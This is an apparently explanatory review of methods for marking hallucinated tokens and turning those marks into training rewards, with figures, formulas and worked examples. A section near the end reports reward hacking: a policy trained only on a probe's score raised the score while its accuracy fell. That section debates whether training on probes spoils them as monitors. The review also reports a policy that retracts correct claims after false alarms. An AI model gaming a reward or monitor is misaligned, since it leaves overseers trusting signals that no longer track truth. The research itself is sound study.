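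For each of 300 examples, two workers marked the same answer. They seldom chose exactly the same span boundaries. They agreed on 92% of sentences about whether there was a factual error, on 83% of sub-sentences about relevance, and on 85% of answers about completeness, though raw agreement tends to be high when most units have no error. Wu and colleagues therefore used these three units for the reward models, even though the workers had marked individual words. A sub-sentence is the text between commas or semicolons, so the second sentence of the Bush answer would become five pieces, one of them just "2001".

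Each reward model is a Longformer, an encoder for long inputs. The relevance and factuality models predict each segment's label at a separator token placed before it. This works because an encoder's hidden state at the separator can reflect the text after it. A segment counts as wrong if it overlaps any span marked as an error. A prediction of "no error" gives a reward of +1, and "has error" gives −1. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score and is trained on pairs of answers with the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

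The reward for token $t$ combines all three with the penalty for drift:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\;w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the reward that model $k$ assigns to segment $j$ of answer $y$. The model divides the answer into $L_k$ segments, and segment $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each reward is applied at the end of its segment. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the KL penalty on each token, where $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before $t$.

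With a perfect factuality scorer, the Bush answer would get +0.5 at the end of its first sentence and −0.5 at the end of its second. The penalty falls on the final period rather than on "2008", but if the answer went on for several paragraphs, this penalty would be far closer to the error than a single score for the whole answer.

#### How accurate the scorers were

The factuality scorer classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, with an F1 of 67.5% for sentences with errors. The ordinary preference model picked the answer that workers preferred in 57.2% of pairs. These accuracies aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. Guessing gets 50% of pairs right. For the factuality scorer, always answering "no error" would probably have been right about 68% of the time, since 68% of its training sentences had no error. The completeness model is easier to compare with the preference model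 because it also compares pairs. It was right 70.9% of the time, although its pairs came from an automatic procedure based on the workers' corrections and were perhaps more consistent than human preferences.

The factuality scorer's mistakes were often on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages instead of copying from them. It did better on errors in direct answers to the question, which matter most. These made up more than 80% of the factual errors that people marked, and the scorer caught over 80% of them.

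#### What happened to the policy

Wu and colleagues used PPO to train one policy with the three reward models and another with the preference model. The factuality scorer marked 74.9% of sentences as free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after ordinary preference training and 81.6% after fine-grained training. These figures alone would be weak evidence because the fine-grained policy was trained against the same scorer, but workers who marked errors in 200 test answers also found the fewest factual errors in that policy's output.

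The advantage in overall quality was less clear. Workers preferred the fine-grained answer in 30.5% of cases and the other answer in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. If all 200 test questions were used, that is 61 wins to 49, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Removing one reward model at a time showed how much each one limited the others. The scores below are the reward models' own, measured on the development set.

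| Training | Sentences with no factual error | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 73.5% | 51.4% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three reward models | 82.5% | 51.6% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 77.1% | 24.9% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 64.0% | 71.6% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 79.9% | 56.5% | 0.123 | 94 |

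Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, it gave short, direct answers that ignored the passages, and it made more factual errors than before reinforcement learning. When asked the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it answered about $2 billion, which the passage gives as the cost of the whole disaster. Without the completeness model, its answers were concise and mostly factual but left out useful background.

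This experiment changed the labels and the location of the reward at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues, on toxic language, comes closer to isolating the effect of location because it used the same existing toxicity scorer throughout. GPT-2's average toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 when the reward covered the whole output, and to 0.081 when each sentence got a reward for how much it changed the score. Rewarding each sentence separately seems to help when the scorer stays the same, at least for toxicity.

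### Labels from edited answers

A correction can show which words are wrong without anyone marking them separately. If an editor changes "2008" to "2009" and leaves the rest alone, the difference between the two versions shows which token was wrong and what should replace it. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed asking annotators to make the smallest edits that would improve the worse answer in each preference pair. In the experiments, the language model Claude 2 made the edits.

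Their reward model gives every token a reward and defines an answer's reward as the average. Training then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the edited answer and the original. If both have $T$ tokens, and if unchanged tokens get the same reward in both versions, those tokens cancel and the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U} r_t^{\text{edited}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U} r_t^{\text{original}}\right)$$

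where $U$ is the set of positions that changed. For the Bush answer, the loss would raise the reward of "2009" relative to "2008" and do nothing else. Real edits often change the length, and a token's reward can depend on the words around it, so the cancellation is only approximate.

An edit can also replace words that were true. In one example from Xu and colleagues, an answer lists iron among the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The editor correctly replaces iron with aluminum, then rewrites a later sentence about the uses of iron because it no longer fits. The scorer would learn to give the original sentence a lower reward, although it was irrelevant rather than false.

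The edited data raised the reward model's accuracy at picking the better response from 58.2% to 85.2%. Part of this increase may reflect Claude 2's writing style, since Claude 2 had edited the preferred answer in every new training pair. Xu and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 46.5% with ordinary preference data, 51.2% with edited data and one reward per answer, and 51.6% with edited data and a reward per token. Nearly all the gain came from the edits. Token rewards added only 0.4 points, and each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so there is no clear sign that they improved the win rate. Token rewards may have sped up training, as PPO reached its best result in two hours instead of four. The win rate measures general quality and does not isolate hallucination.

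### Corrupting correct text: TLDR

TLDR reverses the procedure by starting with correct text and introducing errors. The M-HalDetect dataset has image descriptions with errors marked by hand, but Fu and colleagues wanted many more labels. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B to make a small change to a correct description, such as turning one duck into four or swapping the colors of two objects. They used a second prompt to check that the change was of the intended kind and not just a paraphrase. Comparing the two versions gave a label for each token.

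This produced about 658,000 corrupted descriptions from 109,000 correct ones, plus about 1.2 million each of right and wrong answers to questions about images. Fu and colleagues trained scorers with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The smaller one labeled 98.6% of tokens correctly, which means little because more than 95% of the tokens had no error.

Average precision for the wrong tokens is more informative. This measure ranks all tokens from most to least suspect and averages the precision at successive points down the list. The smaller scorer achieved 41.3% and the larger one 45.7%, compared with 19.7% for a prompted GPT-4o. Token labels hardly improved the judgement of whole answers. The smaller scorer classified 83.1% of them correctly, compared with 81.1% for the same model trained with one label per answer. For errors in spatial relations, the scorer trained on token labels did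 worse, at 60.2% against 74.1%, perhaps because a single mistake on a token is enough to get the whole answer marked wrong.

Corruption gives nearly exact labels, but a text-only model invented the errors on request, and a policy's own mistakes may look different. Fu and colleagues tested this by having people check 100 descriptions from three other models. The scorer's false-negative rate for sentences was between 8.7% and 10.5%, which suggests that the scorer transfers reasonably well to other models' errors, though the sample was small.

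### Labels from several critics: TokenHD

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) labels errors that occur naturally in a model's output. Its method, TokenHD, is for mathematical solutions, where "hallucination" includes faulty logic and wrong intermediate results. GPT-4o mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four other models quoted the passages they marked as wrong. Only 64% of the quotations matched the solution exactly, but 98% did after another model repaired their wording.

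TokenHD averages the critics' verdicts, so a token's label can be any number from 0 to 1. Weak critics make a simple average less accurate, so Min, Pang and colleagues chose weights that brought the average close to labels from stronger models on a small validation set. With all four critics, weighting raised the labels' F1 from 60.2% to 78.2%.

Wrong tokens are rare, so an ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the scorer toward low scores everywhere. TokenHD uses a weighted version:

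$$\ell_i = -\big[\,q\,a_i\log s_i + (1-q)(1-a_i)\log(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

where $q$ is the share of tokens in the answer that count as correct. Take the earlier answer with 600 tokens, of which 18 are wrong. Here $q$ is 0.97, so each wrong token has a weight of 0.97 and each correct one 0.03. The total weight is about 17.5 on each side, and the 18 wrong tokens count for as much as the 582 correct ones.

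The training set had about 49,000 solutions, and the scorers ranged from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smallest scorer had a token-level F1 of 63.6% on solutions with errors, and the largest had 64.6%. Among the critics, GPT-4.1 scored 46.6% and o4-mini 71.4%. GPT-5 and o3 produced the answer key, so these figures measure agreement with stronger models. People who reviewed a sample of the answer key with help from another language model rated it 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science.

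Scorer size made more difference on solutions with no errors. The smallest scorer wrongly marked 5.2% of their tokens and the largest 1.3%. In a correct answer of 600 tokens, that would be about 31 false marks for the smallest scorer and 8 for the largest. Each false mark can penalize correct text during training.

TokenHD also did 30 to 57 points better than a 72-billion-parameter model that scores solutions step by step. That test was rather one-sided, since it gave every token in a step the same score and then measured how well the scores located individual faulty tokens, so a step-level model could identify every faulty step and still do badly.

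The scorer transferred well to solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and an open Qwen model, but less well to Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the largest scorer's F1 on MATH-500 was 41.4%. Its F1 was 49.4% and 41.3% on two sets of programming problems, with GPT-4o mini still writing the answers. Min, Pang and colleagues then added Gemini's mathematical solutions and code from both models to the training data. F1 on code rose to 73.6% and 70.2%, though the scorer also marked more correct code as wrong. F1 on Gemini's mathematics only reached 42.5%. More data therefore seems to help more with new subjects than with some differences between policies.

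### Training the scorer against a generator: Hallucination Self-Play

A scorer trained on a fixed source of errors eventually learns little more from it. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, start with two copies of one model, a generator that writes unfaithful answers and a detector that tries to catch them. The detector keeps its original output layer and writes out a list of wrong spans. It first learns from RAGTruth's human labels. A version that reasons before answering learns instead from its own reasoning, kept only where the resulting spans covered the human marks. The two models then take turns training, with 10,000 samples per stage.

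The generator's reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of ten attempts in which the detector catches the hallucination. If the detector catches it three times, the reward is 0.7. If the detector never catches it, the reward is zero, because such an error may be too hard to learn from.

A true answer also earns this reward, because the detector correctly labels it faithful. Yang and colleagues therefore reward an answer only if it omits the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the documents. They also penalize evasive replies. With these checks, nine of ten sampled answers were hallucinated, but none were when they removed the first check.

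The detector's reward also has a gap because it depends only on whether the detector calls the answer hallucinated. A detector that lists the wrong words in a hallucinated answer still gets full credit. Yang and colleagues evaluate whole answers too, so their results show better detection of hallucinated answers but don't establish whether the detector marks words more accurately.

On RAGTruth, one round raised a 7-billion-parameter detector's average F1 from 78.9% to 80.5%. The version that reasons first went from 70.1% to 74.3% over three rounds, about level with GPT-4o. Its F1 on text written from structured data rose by 9 points, although the generated data contained only answers to questions.

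A 4-billion-parameter detector's average score on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets, rose from 82.5% to 83.8% after one round and 84.4% after two. In a control run with an unchanging generator, the score rose to 83.3% after the first round but fell to 73.6% after the second, because more training on the same kind of error made the detector worse at recognizing other kinds.

### Price, accuracy and aging

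Machine labels are far cheaper than human ones. RAGTruth's annotators earned $25 an hour, and two of them labeled every response. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) estimates that the question-answering portion of RAGTruth cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer. For the paper's own dataset, PsiloQA, various models answered questions about Wikipedia passages without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the errors. Labeling cost an estimated $535, and the training set has 63,792 answers in 14 languages, so each answer cost less than a cent to label.

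GPT-4o's marks were also fairly accurate. Rykov and colleagues had three people mark 100 of the English answers and measured overlap as the number of characters both sides marked divided by the number either side marked. The people's marks overlapped with one another's by 76.8% on average, and GPT-4o's overlapped with their combined marks by 71.0%. But GPT-4o was given the passage and the correct answer, and most of the spans were shorter than five words. A long answer with no reference would be harder and more expensive to label.

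A scorer can mark errors for people to correct. When Fu and colleagues asked three annotators to correct image descriptions, each correction took 33 seconds on average with TLDR's marks and 111 seconds when the annotators knew only that the description contained an error. The researchers did not compare the quality of the corrections, so it is unclear whether annotators overlooked errors that the scorer had missed.

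Every label describes text from a particular model, but the policy changes during training. Wu and colleagues chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with their reward models because those models were trained on text from T5-large and might not generalize. The text from a policy in training differs less from the labeled text than ChatGPT's does, but it shifts toward whatever the scorer rewards.

Even if the scorer's accuracy holds up, its flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's answers to RAGTruth's questions contained a hallucination, compared with 4.4% of GPT-4's. Suppose that a scorer catches 75% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Then 89% of its flags on Llama's answers would be correct, but only 26% of its flags on GPT-4's. As a policy learns to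 make fewer errors, a growing share of an unchanged scorer's penalties would therefore fall on clean answers.

The obvious remedy is to label fresh rollouts and retrain the scorer as the policy changes, and cheap labels help most here. Labeling 10,000 new answers would cost about $80 at PsiloQA's price, compared with $16,500 and 1,000 hours of work at Wu and colleagues' rates.

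## Reading hallucination from the model's own activations

A separately trained scorer needs its own language model. A probe instead uses the activations of a model that is already running, often the policy itself. Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes, including the hidden states described earlier. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the hidden state at each token $i$ from one of the model's layers and computes $p_i$, the estimated probability that the token is part of a hallucination. It uses the same formula as a scorer's output layer, but training fits only that formula's few thousand parameters and leaves the language model unchanged.

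A probe takes very little compute to run. The policy has already computed the hidden states of any text it writes, so the probe only has to multiply and add. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), this takes less than half a millisecond per answer. A second large model would have to run the whole answer through all its layers, and its parameters would take up memory. Much of this saving disappears if the probe is attached to a separate model that rereads the text, because running that model takes nearly all the time. A probe may lose little accuracy. *Right Makes Might* (2026), a paper on reasoning, cites work in which a linear probe predicted rewards nearly as well as a full reward model.

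### Recall and truth

Activations can carry information about hallucination because a model processes familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The early layers build up a representation of Obama, the middle layers pass it to the last token, and the upper layers extract the city. For an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has little to retrieve but may still answer "Portland". A probe can learn to recognize this difference in processing.

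The difference concerns recall, however, and a model can recall the wrong thing. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association between him and the city. Cheang and colleagues sorted Llama 3 8B's errors by blocking its access to the subject's name and measuring how much its prediction changed. They then tested several detectors using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random error higher than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that depended little on the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that came from a strong association.

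Errors of the second kind made up 16% of the total, and about 29% for the most popular subjects. The wrong date in the Bush answer may be one of them, since 2008 was a year of his presidency and probably appears often beside his name. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions it had got wrong, it learned to decline 82% of those with weak associations but only 33% of those with strong ones, which are errors of the second kind.

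Two recent papers also found that activations added little to signals that are easier to obtain. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the question at predicting whether answers were correct, a gain within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports reliable gains of 0.002 to 0.06 in AUC over signals from the model's output. The gains were smallest on a task where the other signals were already almost perfect. Probes may add more on long answers, where the difficulty of the question is little help in predicting which words are wrong.

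### Finding false names and dates as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes for long answers. They first wrote LongFact++, a set of prompts about ten times the size of the 2,280-prompt LongFact set. It contains questions about specialized topics, famous people and landmark court cases, as well as requests for research summaries with citations. They wrote each prompt to elicit as many specific details as possible, which encourages the model to make checkable mistakes.

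Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labeled the entities in each answer, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. Entities suit this labeling because Claude can copy them word for word from the answer, whereas verifiers such as SAFE rewrite claims, so their verdicts no longer map to the original tokens. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information, so, as with VeriScore, obscure but true details can count as errors.

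Claude's labels were fairly accurate. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a second test, the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked.

Half of the labeled spans were five tokens or longer, and often only one or two of those tokens were wrong. The training loss allows for this:

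$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a single label, $y_i$ is the label of token $i$, and $y_s$ is the label of span $s$. The weight $c_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The first term trains the probe on every token, and the second trains it only on the highest-scoring token in each span. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. If "January 20, 2008" is labeled as hallucinated, the probe can eventually reach a low loss by giving only "2008" a high score, whereas if the date is correct, every token in it has to score low.

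Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. Adapters change the model's output, so the loss includes a penalty to limit the change. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The uncertainty measures use the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, the probability of the chosen token, or the disagreement in meaning among ten sampled continuations.

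| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, mathematical solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For the long answers, these figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, including the mistaken ones. The TriviaQA labels come from an answer key, but the test includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, which probably makes it easier.

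A probe with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. With the threshold set to flag 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. In an answer with 50 entities, 10 of them hallucinated, it would catch about 7 and wrongly flag 4. The researchers also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. They had to give up about half of the correct answers to reduce hallucinations meaningfully. They conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

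The probes mostly transferred well across answer lengths and models. Those trained only on long answers did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, but probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A probe on one model could also detect hallucinations in another model's text, though it usually scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The signal therefore seems to depend mostly on how a model processes text, and less on whether it wrote that text. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues got much worse results by asking the model directly whether particular sentences contained a hallucination, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68.

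Entity labels do not suit every error, because a sentence can name a real senator and a real treaty but invent the senator's opposition to it. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase when this happened, but the method does not target such errors.

### Features as Rewards: four probes and a frozen model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train a policy. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and published the method in February 2026. Their policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. It learned to repair its own errors, either by correcting a claim or by retracting it. The method uses four probes:

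- The localization probe divides an answer into entities by predicting whether each token belongs with the one before it.
- The classification probe estimates whether an entity is hallucinated.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction fixed the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdrew the part that was wrong.

All four are small attention networks, which can combine information from many tokens, unlike the linear probe above.

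Gemma wrote four answers to each LongFact++ prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 4.97 million entities from them. Gemini checked each entity twice with web search, in batches of ten, and labeled 65% supported, 23% unsupported and 12% unclear. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported entities, and Gemini graded about 659,000 of these attempts, again with web search. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections worked, compared with 69% of its retractions.

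During reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them to supply activations for the first two probes. When the classification probe scores an entity at 0.7 or higher, the policy receives a separate prompt saying that the entity may be wrong, with instructions to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The policy writes 32 responses for each entity. The frozen Gemma checks that they are readable and specific, and the correction or retraction probe then scores them using the frozen model's activations. As in GRPO, a response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group's average.

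Retractions are easier than corrections, so Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections, and gave no reward for maintaining a claim. They also adjusted the retraction reward during training to aim for 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

The method therefore rewards repairs to an answer but never directly penalizes the original wrong words, so any improvement in the policy's first drafts is a side effect of learning to repair them.

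In one test answer, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signaling business in 2005, then said it was not aware of such a case that year and advised the reader to check. Gemini accepted the retraction because the real decision came in 2019, although the answer never gave the right year. In another answer, the policy invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court tax case, and then said that the case did not seem to exist, which Gemini counted as a failed retraction.

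### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. At test time, the system generates 32 possible repairs for each flagged entity, takes the most common action among them, and uses the matching probe to choose the best repair of that type. The table breaks down the result, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
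|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, without repairs in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Repairs placed in the text as the policy writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the errors that repairs resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points would remain if a developer released the trained policy without its probes. Answers averaged 63.6 entities before training and 63.4 after, so this improvement did not come from saying less. When the text included repairs, the average fell to 59.1, a much smaller drop than in hallucinations.

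The 35 points come from how a repair affects the text that follows. A policy that has just corrected a false name is less likely to build further claims on it, and it may also become more careful in general. Much of this effect does not require reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an article about the paper for general readers, placing the original Gemma's repairs in its own text gave a 24.9-point reduction at this stage. In total, the original Gemma with the same probes hallucinated about 31% less.

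Supervised training on the graded repairs raised the overall reduction to 39.4% in a single run, but it did not reduce errors in the policy's first drafts, so reinforcement learning seems to account for the 10 points.

The last 13 points are a net figure. When the text included repairs, the two detection probes that together act as a monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Of the errors they caught, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. More than half of the successful repairs were therefore retractions, which replace a false claim with an admission of doubt.

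False alarms became more harmful with training. Before training, the policy left the claim alone in roughly 30% to 45% of false alarms. Afterwards it almost never did, probably because maintaining a claim earned no reward. The researchers counted about 3.1 successful repairs per answer and 0.9 unnecessary changes to claims that were not wrong. In about 3% of answers, a bad repair disrupted the rest of the text. For example, the policy denied knowing the court case in the question and then kept retracting its own statements.

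Gemini performed the final evaluation with the same prompts and search tools that produced the probes' labels, so its systematic mistakes could affect both the labels and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but a different judge would have given stronger evidence. Other abilities changed little. Gemini chose the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of blind comparisons, and the largest drop on ten standard benchmarks was 2 points.

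### The cost of the reward

Over the first 300 training steps, Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards. This is the price of running 128 GPUs for 12.43 hours at $2.40 per GPU-hour. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much:

$$32{,}768 \text{ repairs per step} \times 300 \text{ steps} \times \frac{\$35}{1{,}000 \text{ searches}} = \$344{,}064$$

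The Gemini estimate covers only search fees, at one search per repair. It leaves out the fees for the text Gemini reads and writes, the time waiting for its answers, and the extra repairs that are graded and then discarded during training. Including these would widen the gap. But training with a more accurate grader might take fewer steps to reach the same result.

The comparison also omits a larger cost, that of labeling the probes' training data. Checking 4.97 million entities twice in batches of ten takes about a million requests, and grading the repairs takes another 659,000. If each request used one search at the same fee, the labels would cost roughly $58,000. Adding this to the $3,818 reduces the advantage from about 90-fold to about sixfold. Developers pay for the labels only once, so the advantage would grow if they reused the probes in later training runs.

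Goodfire's article gives a different figure, roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps, and doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is far more than the cost of computing the probes alone. The frozen Gemma processes all the text, judges the readability of the repairs, and takes up memory throughout training. So the method doesn't need a separately trained reward model, but it still keeps an extra copy of a 12-billion-parameter model in the training loop.

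Prasad and colleagues tried a cheaper judge by asking Gemma to grade its own repairs in words, then used those grades to choose among 256 candidates. Choosing with the probes instead gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the policy hallucinate more, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment with the final method.

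If Gemma's activations contain better information than its written judgements, it is unclear why the model doesn't use that information. Goodfire suggests that the model may not reliably distinguish tasks that call for facts from those that call for invention, that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or that the parts of the network that check facts may be poorly connected to those that generate text.

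### The dispute over training on probes

Critics object that training a model on an interpretability signal can make the signal uninformative. A probe is useful because its score correlates with whether a claim is true. Training rewards the score itself, so the policy may learn to raise it without becoming more accurate. Developers would then lose the probe as both a monitor and a reward. Much of this criticism concerned Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay on using interpretability to guide training. Some critics value probes mainly as an independent check on a finished model, which works only if developers haven't trained the model on the probes' scores.

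Goodfire's main reply is that the rewards come from a frozen model, so the policy's reward depends only on the text it writes, not on its own activations. The readability checks also limit what kinds of text can earn a reward.

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the probes still ranked repairs well after training. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 repairs, with activations from either the frozen original Gemma or the trained policy, and used Gemini to judge the results. About 55% of the chosen repairs succeeded with either set of activations. The probes therefore still worked on the trained policy's activations, although training had used only the frozen model's.

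This is reasonable evidence against a collapse within 360 steps, but the probes did become less useful for choosing repairs. Before training, choosing from 32 candidates instead of taking a single one raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. After training, it rose only from 52% to 55%. Perhaps the trained policy's candidates were more alike, or the policy had already learned most of what it could from the probes. Freezing the model doesn't correct a probe's mistakes, so a policy could still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the result.

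Two negative results support the critics, but both are weak evidence about hallucination. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested internal features of a robot-control model as a reward. Choosing high-scoring actions succeeded in one of four trials, no better than choosing at random, while the unmodified model succeeded in all four. The experiment involved no training and no language model, and four trials are too few to establish much.

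The other result comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project report in which Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) actually trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. Their probe identified correct solutions with an AUC of 0.98. When the probe's score was the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Unlike Goodfire, they updated the model that supplied the activations to the latest policy each round, so the experiment did not test a permanently frozen model.

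The same probe was useful when it was not the sole source of reward. Using it to choose among 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Yeung and Ramaswamy also trained a policy on the probe's score multiplied by the result of an exact arithmetic check, and the policy's accuracy did not collapse. For factual claims, the nearest equivalent to that check is a search-based verifier, whose expense Goodfire's probes were meant to avoid.

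## Turning token scores into training updates

Once a scorer or verifier has marked the wrong words, the training algorithm still needs an advantage for every token in the answer. Suppose that a 200-token answer has 4 wrong tokens, 60 tokens that belong to supported claims, and 136 neutral tokens that make no checkable claim. The same marks can lead to very different updates:

| Rule | Each wrong token | Each supported token | Each neutral token | Sum |
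|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer penalty | −1 | −1 | −1 | −200 |
| Penalty on wrong tokens only | −1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Fixed reward for supported tokens | −1 | +1 | 0 | +56 |
| Balanced credit | −1 | +4/60 | 0 | 0 |

The whole-answer penalty lowers the probability of all 200 tokens, so 98% of it falls on tokens that are not wrong. Some of this cancels out over many rollouts, but the signal from the four wrong tokens is still diluted. Penalizing only the wrong tokens prevents this dilution, but the policy can then avoid penalties by making fewer claims. A fixed reward of +1 for each supported token instead encourages padding, because ten more tokens of true but unnecessary detail would raise the sum from +56 to +66. With balanced credit, the sum would stay at zero, and each supported token would get 4/70 instead of 4/60.

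These proportions are realistic. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, had the open model Qwen3-8B write eight answers to each question in FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with source documents. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, and the median was 1.87%. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one answer with a hallucination. A reward that fails any answer with an error would therefore often penalize a whole answer for about 3% of its tokens.

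### RLFH: rewards for each statement

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, use the policy as its own verifier. In their method, RLFH, the policy splits each rollout into sentences and then into single claims, which they call statements. It compares each statement with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and labels it correct, wrong or vague, with separate labels for hedged statements. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5. Each statement then gets a truthfulness reward, and each sentence an informativeness reward:

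$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\,|g(k_{\text{info}})|,\qquad r_{\text{info}} = \beta\log\Big(\mu+\max\big(\epsilon,\textstyle\sum_{i} g(k^i_{\text{info}})\big)\Big)$$

Here $k_{\text{truth}}$ and $k_{\text{info}}$ are the two labels, and $f$ and $g$ are tables of hand-picked numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, $f$ is 0.45 for a correct statement, −1.0 for a vague one and −1.7 for a wrong one, while $g$ runs from −0.2 for the least informative statements to 1.25 for the most informative. The sum is over the statements in one sentence. The constants are $\alpha=1$, $\beta=1.2$, $\mu=1$ and $\epsilon=-0.9$. A text-matching step finds the token where each statement ends in the answer and puts the truthfulness reward there.

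The second sentence of the Bush answer makes three claims. If the judge rates each of them 3 for informativeness, $g$ is 0.75. The two true claims add 0.34 each and the false date subtracts 1.28. The informativeness reward, which counts the false claim too, adds 1.41, for a total of 0.81. The total would be 2.43 with the correct date and 1.77 with no end date, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by giving the date only if it is more than about 60% likely to be right. The reward tables set this confidence threshold, and the values that Wen and colleagues chose for Llama 3.1 8B penalize errors more, which raises it to about 75%.

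RLFH trains with PPO, which passes rewards backwards through the text to compute each token's advantage. At the setting Wen and colleagues used, a token ten places before the penalty receives 60% of it and a token fifty places before receives 8%, ignoring the value model's estimates. Part of the penalty for "2008" therefore reaches the words before it, including those that led the model to give a date.

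#### Moving the same feedback

Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They then measured factual precision on HotpotQA, a second question set and the FActScore biographies, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They also varied where the policy received the reward, giving the same kind of feedback as one sum for the whole answer, at the end of each sentence, or at the end of each statement.

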